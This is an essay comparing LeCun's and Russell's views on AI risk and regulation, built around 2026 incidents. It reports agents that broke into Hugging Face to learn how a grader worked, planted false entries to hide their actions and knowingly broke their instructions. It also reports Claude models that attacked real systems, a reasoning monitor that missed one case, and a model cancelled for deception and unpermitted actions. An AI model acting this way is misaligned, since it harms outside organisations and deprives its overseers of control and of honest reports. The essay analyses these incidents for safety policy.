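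The attack began with a flaw in the test. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the secret codes within hours, but believed that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes they already had.

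The instructions allowed only one way into each target. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. About 7 percent of the records contained false entries, which agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions from the grader. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

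OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The company found a weakness that had let the agents take control of the system. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness and replaced the system. Replacing it also erased messages that agents had left there. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. The airline that flew the Comet made a similar mistake in 1954, when it resumed flights after repairs that missed the cause of the first crash.

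The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the basic facts of the attack.

### The incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. A second search found a fourth case, from January. Each time, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test wrongly and left the connection open.

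In July the company called these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models themselves. (A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test.) It withdrew that judgment in September, when Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the first three cases:

| Model | How it interpreted signs that the target was real | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed the exercise included it | Continued the attack |
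| Claude Mythos 5 | It kept concluding that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | It took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake | Stopped |

Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from various points in these records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given stronger evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model, which had stopped in the actual incident, usually kept going in the reruns, so it may have stopped by luck. The assessment concludes that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide anything.

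In its July review, Anthropic had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But when researchers rebuilt a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The incidents were rare mostly because the situation was rare, so a long record without accidents would have been little evidence of how the model would behave once a test went wrong.

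### Bad engineering or bad objectives

LeCun told Forlini on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He blamed the companies, saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun is right that better engineering would have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had turned them off for the test. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the quality of the sandboxes, so their report does not show whether LeCun's description of them is accurate.

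However, a leaky sandbox cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do." That is wrong if he meant the instructions at OpenAI, which the agents knew they were breaking. It is closer to the truth if he meant the score they were trying to raise, but then he is describing Russell's main worry, a machine that pursues the objective it has absorbed and ignores what people wanted. Russell would expect better sandboxes to contain such a machine for a while but not to change its objective.

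LeCun made part of this point himself in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Chinese financial news site JRJ, he acknowledged that people can get round the safety limits of language models and that fine-tuning alone can hardly control the models completely. He again proposed putting guardrails in a planner, and admitted this would not be simple but considered it an engineering problem. He also thought AI might eventually favour those who defend computer systems, because they usually have more resources than attackers and can share information more openly.

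That autumn, Russell was reacting to a different event. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after tests showed deceptive behaviour. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, whose headline also attributes to him the view that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Pearl thinks the model "mostly just screwed up", which seems fair. Still, acting without permission was also the central fault in July, and OpenAI's next planned model had become worse at avoiding it.

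### LeCun's claim about brakes

LeCun claimed in 2019 that nobody would be stupid enough to build a super-intelligent machine without safeguards, any more than a car without brakes. The companies in 2026 had safeguards, but they had turned some of them off on purpose to test how well the models could hack without filters, which is sensible to measure before releasing a model. They relied on the sandbox to contain any damage, but it failed.

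LeCun's explanation of the incidents undermines his earlier reason for not worrying. That reason was reassuring only if designers could be trusted to make safeguards that work, and he tells Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the people most likely to build a very powerful machine are poor at one of the basic skills needed to contain it. He could still say that his claim holds, because these models were not super-intelligent and their designers had included a safeguard.

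His best reply is that people take more care when the stakes are higher. Aircraft makers are more careful than toy makers, and a company that believed its machine could take over the world would presumably check its sandbox more carefully. The incidents cannot refute this, but they do show that OpenAI and Anthropic made serious mistakes while testing a skill they already considered dangerous.

The failures also came from combinations of conditions that nobody had planned for. The OpenAI failure required impossible exercises, a shared internal system, thousands of agents running at once and a false belief about the grader. Brakes are a poor comparison for safeguards against this kind of failure, because a car maker knows in advance that every car will need to stop.

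### Harm before human-level AI

None of the models involved was at human level by the stricter tests, but they still caused harm. The design that caused it, a language model with tools, already exists, so safety work on such agents cannot be premature.

LeCun can accept this and still think it premature to debate human extinction. He has never objected to fixing existing systems. The incidents involved stolen data and damaged systems, but nobody permanently lost control of anything, so they are weak evidence that a catastrophe is near. They are stronger evidence against the claim that researchers have nothing useful to study until someone designs human-level AI, because researchers can now study real agents that ignore limits, cooperate without permission and come up with justifications for continuing. Some of what they learn may apply to later machines.

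The incidents also provide mixed evidence so far for LeCun's expectation that people will learn from small failures as AI improves. In Anthropic's rebuilt test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company thinks changes to its training may explain part of the improvement, but it did not find a single root cause. It is also cautious about the figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

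One result suggests that safeguards that work on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors caught two of the three main incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

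### LeCun and SB 1047

LeCun thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave research and development alone. He applied this principle to SB 1047, a bill California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. If the model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, the state could have sued the developer for failing to take reasonable care.

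LeCun argued that the bill was based on imaginary dangers and that developers would stop releasing models openly if they were liable for other people's misuse. His employer, Meta, released models openly at the time. Russell supported the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

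LeCun's position in October 2026 is similar, although he accepts some rules. Park reports that in Seoul he compared AI favourably with jets, assuming proper safety standards. Jets need a government certificate before carrying passengers. If LeCun wants AI standards of that kind, he wants more regulation than most AI developers face today.

The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for rules that apply only to products. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A law on applications would not have covered the test, because there was no application. LeCun could reply that laws against hacking and negligence also apply to research laboratories, but those laws mostly punish people after the damage. SB 1047 would have applied to the laboratory's work, since its duties began before training, although the break-in was far less serious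 than the disasters the bill was written to prevent.

### Russell and proof before building

Russell once held a view close to LeCun's. In a January 2026 interview, he said that when he wrote the first edition of his textbook in the mid-1990s, he thought dangerous AI was very far away and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. Nobody had a road map to human-level AI then, but he could see that one might take shape, so he started to work on control without waiting for a design or a forecast that one was close.

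In October 2025 Russell signed a short statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the January interview, he said he did not mean this as a call for an outright ban. He then applied the same two conditions to AGI. That demand is much stricter than the statement's, because AGI would presumably come before superintelligence.

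Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe and benefits people before it is allowed. He admits that "safe" is hard to define for AI. An aircraft is safe if it comes down only when intended, but a general-purpose machine can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes "behavioral red lines", a list of things that no AI system may ever do. His examples are copying itself without permission, pretending to be human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. A ban on breaking into other people's computers would fit on the same list.

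Testing alone could not provide the proof he wants. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the most that testers can say with 95 percent confidence is that its failure rate is below about

3 / n

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. Russell has said that he would accept a risk of extinction of at most one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million tests. In the January interview he said the acceptable level was probably zero, which no number of tests could show. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and Anthropic says its checks before release gave no sign that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. Russell's standard therefore requires a mathematical argument about how the system works. The off-switch result is such an argument, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can yet guarantee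 in a real machine.

LeCun would object that nobody could have proved a turbojet safe in 1920. This is a good objection to demanding proof today for an unknown machine, but Russell's rule would require proof only after developers had a design and before they built it. The time between the design and a dangerous machine could then never be shorter than the time the safety work needs. If that work takes ten years and a company could build the machine in four, the rule would add six years.

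If every country enforced such a rule, LeCun's plan to wait for a design would be safe. Russell's wish to start early makes most sense if the rule does not exist or if some countries would ignore it. Starting early would also help under the rule, since each useful year of work before the design would shorten the delay afterwards. But if aligning AI with human goals is impossible, no developer could ever meet the standard, and the delay would become permanent.

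### Rules that start at a threshold

A compromise is to tie safeguards to what AI can do. A company or government names a worrying ability in advance and decides which precautions must be in place when a model reaches it. This doesn't require knowing when human-level AI will arrive or how it will be designed. It also avoids a weakness of SB 1047, whose computation threshold would have become less meaningful as developers learned to train better models with less computation.

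Anthropic has had a policy of this type since September 2023. One of its thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes what the company said about this threshold. In a system card (a report published with a new model) dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than its existing ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

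Basing a threshold on expected rather than measured ability makes a large practical difference. Suppose new safeguards take a year to put in place. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that year. A company that waits until it measures a dangerous ability will spend the year running models well past the threshold, while one that acts on its forecast can have the safeguards ready in time. This is the dispute between LeCun and Russell on a small scale, and Anthropic's decision to count expected progress follows Russell's reasoning. But forecasts can be wrong. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, so even a threshold based on expected ability may take effect late.

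LeCun could object that expected progress is not evidence of danger. The threshold measures the speed of research, and faster research on language models may not bring anyone closer to the design he thinks is missing. The threshold would also give a lot of influence to people whose judgment he distrusts. He told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded", and that many people who work on AI safety have "an agenda to push". If a government made such thresholds compulsory, it would be regulating research, which he has opposed since before SB 1047. A threshold based on measured ability to cause harm, such as skill at hacking, should bother him less.

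Russell could object that the company sets the threshold, judges whether its models have crossed it and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy "a voluntary framework", and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why the choice of judge matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, about four months before the company announced it. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

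Competition gives companies a reason to judge themselves leniently. In Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Russell says he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but none can do it alone without losing to rivals and being dismissed by investors. He calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to leave the decision to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said similar things. Moon (2026), *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has not solved its safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In its September assessment, Anthropic supported a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify.

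A legal threshold with an independent judge would answer much of this objection. Russell would still think the threshold came too late, since a company can usually measure a dangerous ability only after building a model that has it. In the Hugging Face case, the test meant to measure the ability caused the harm.
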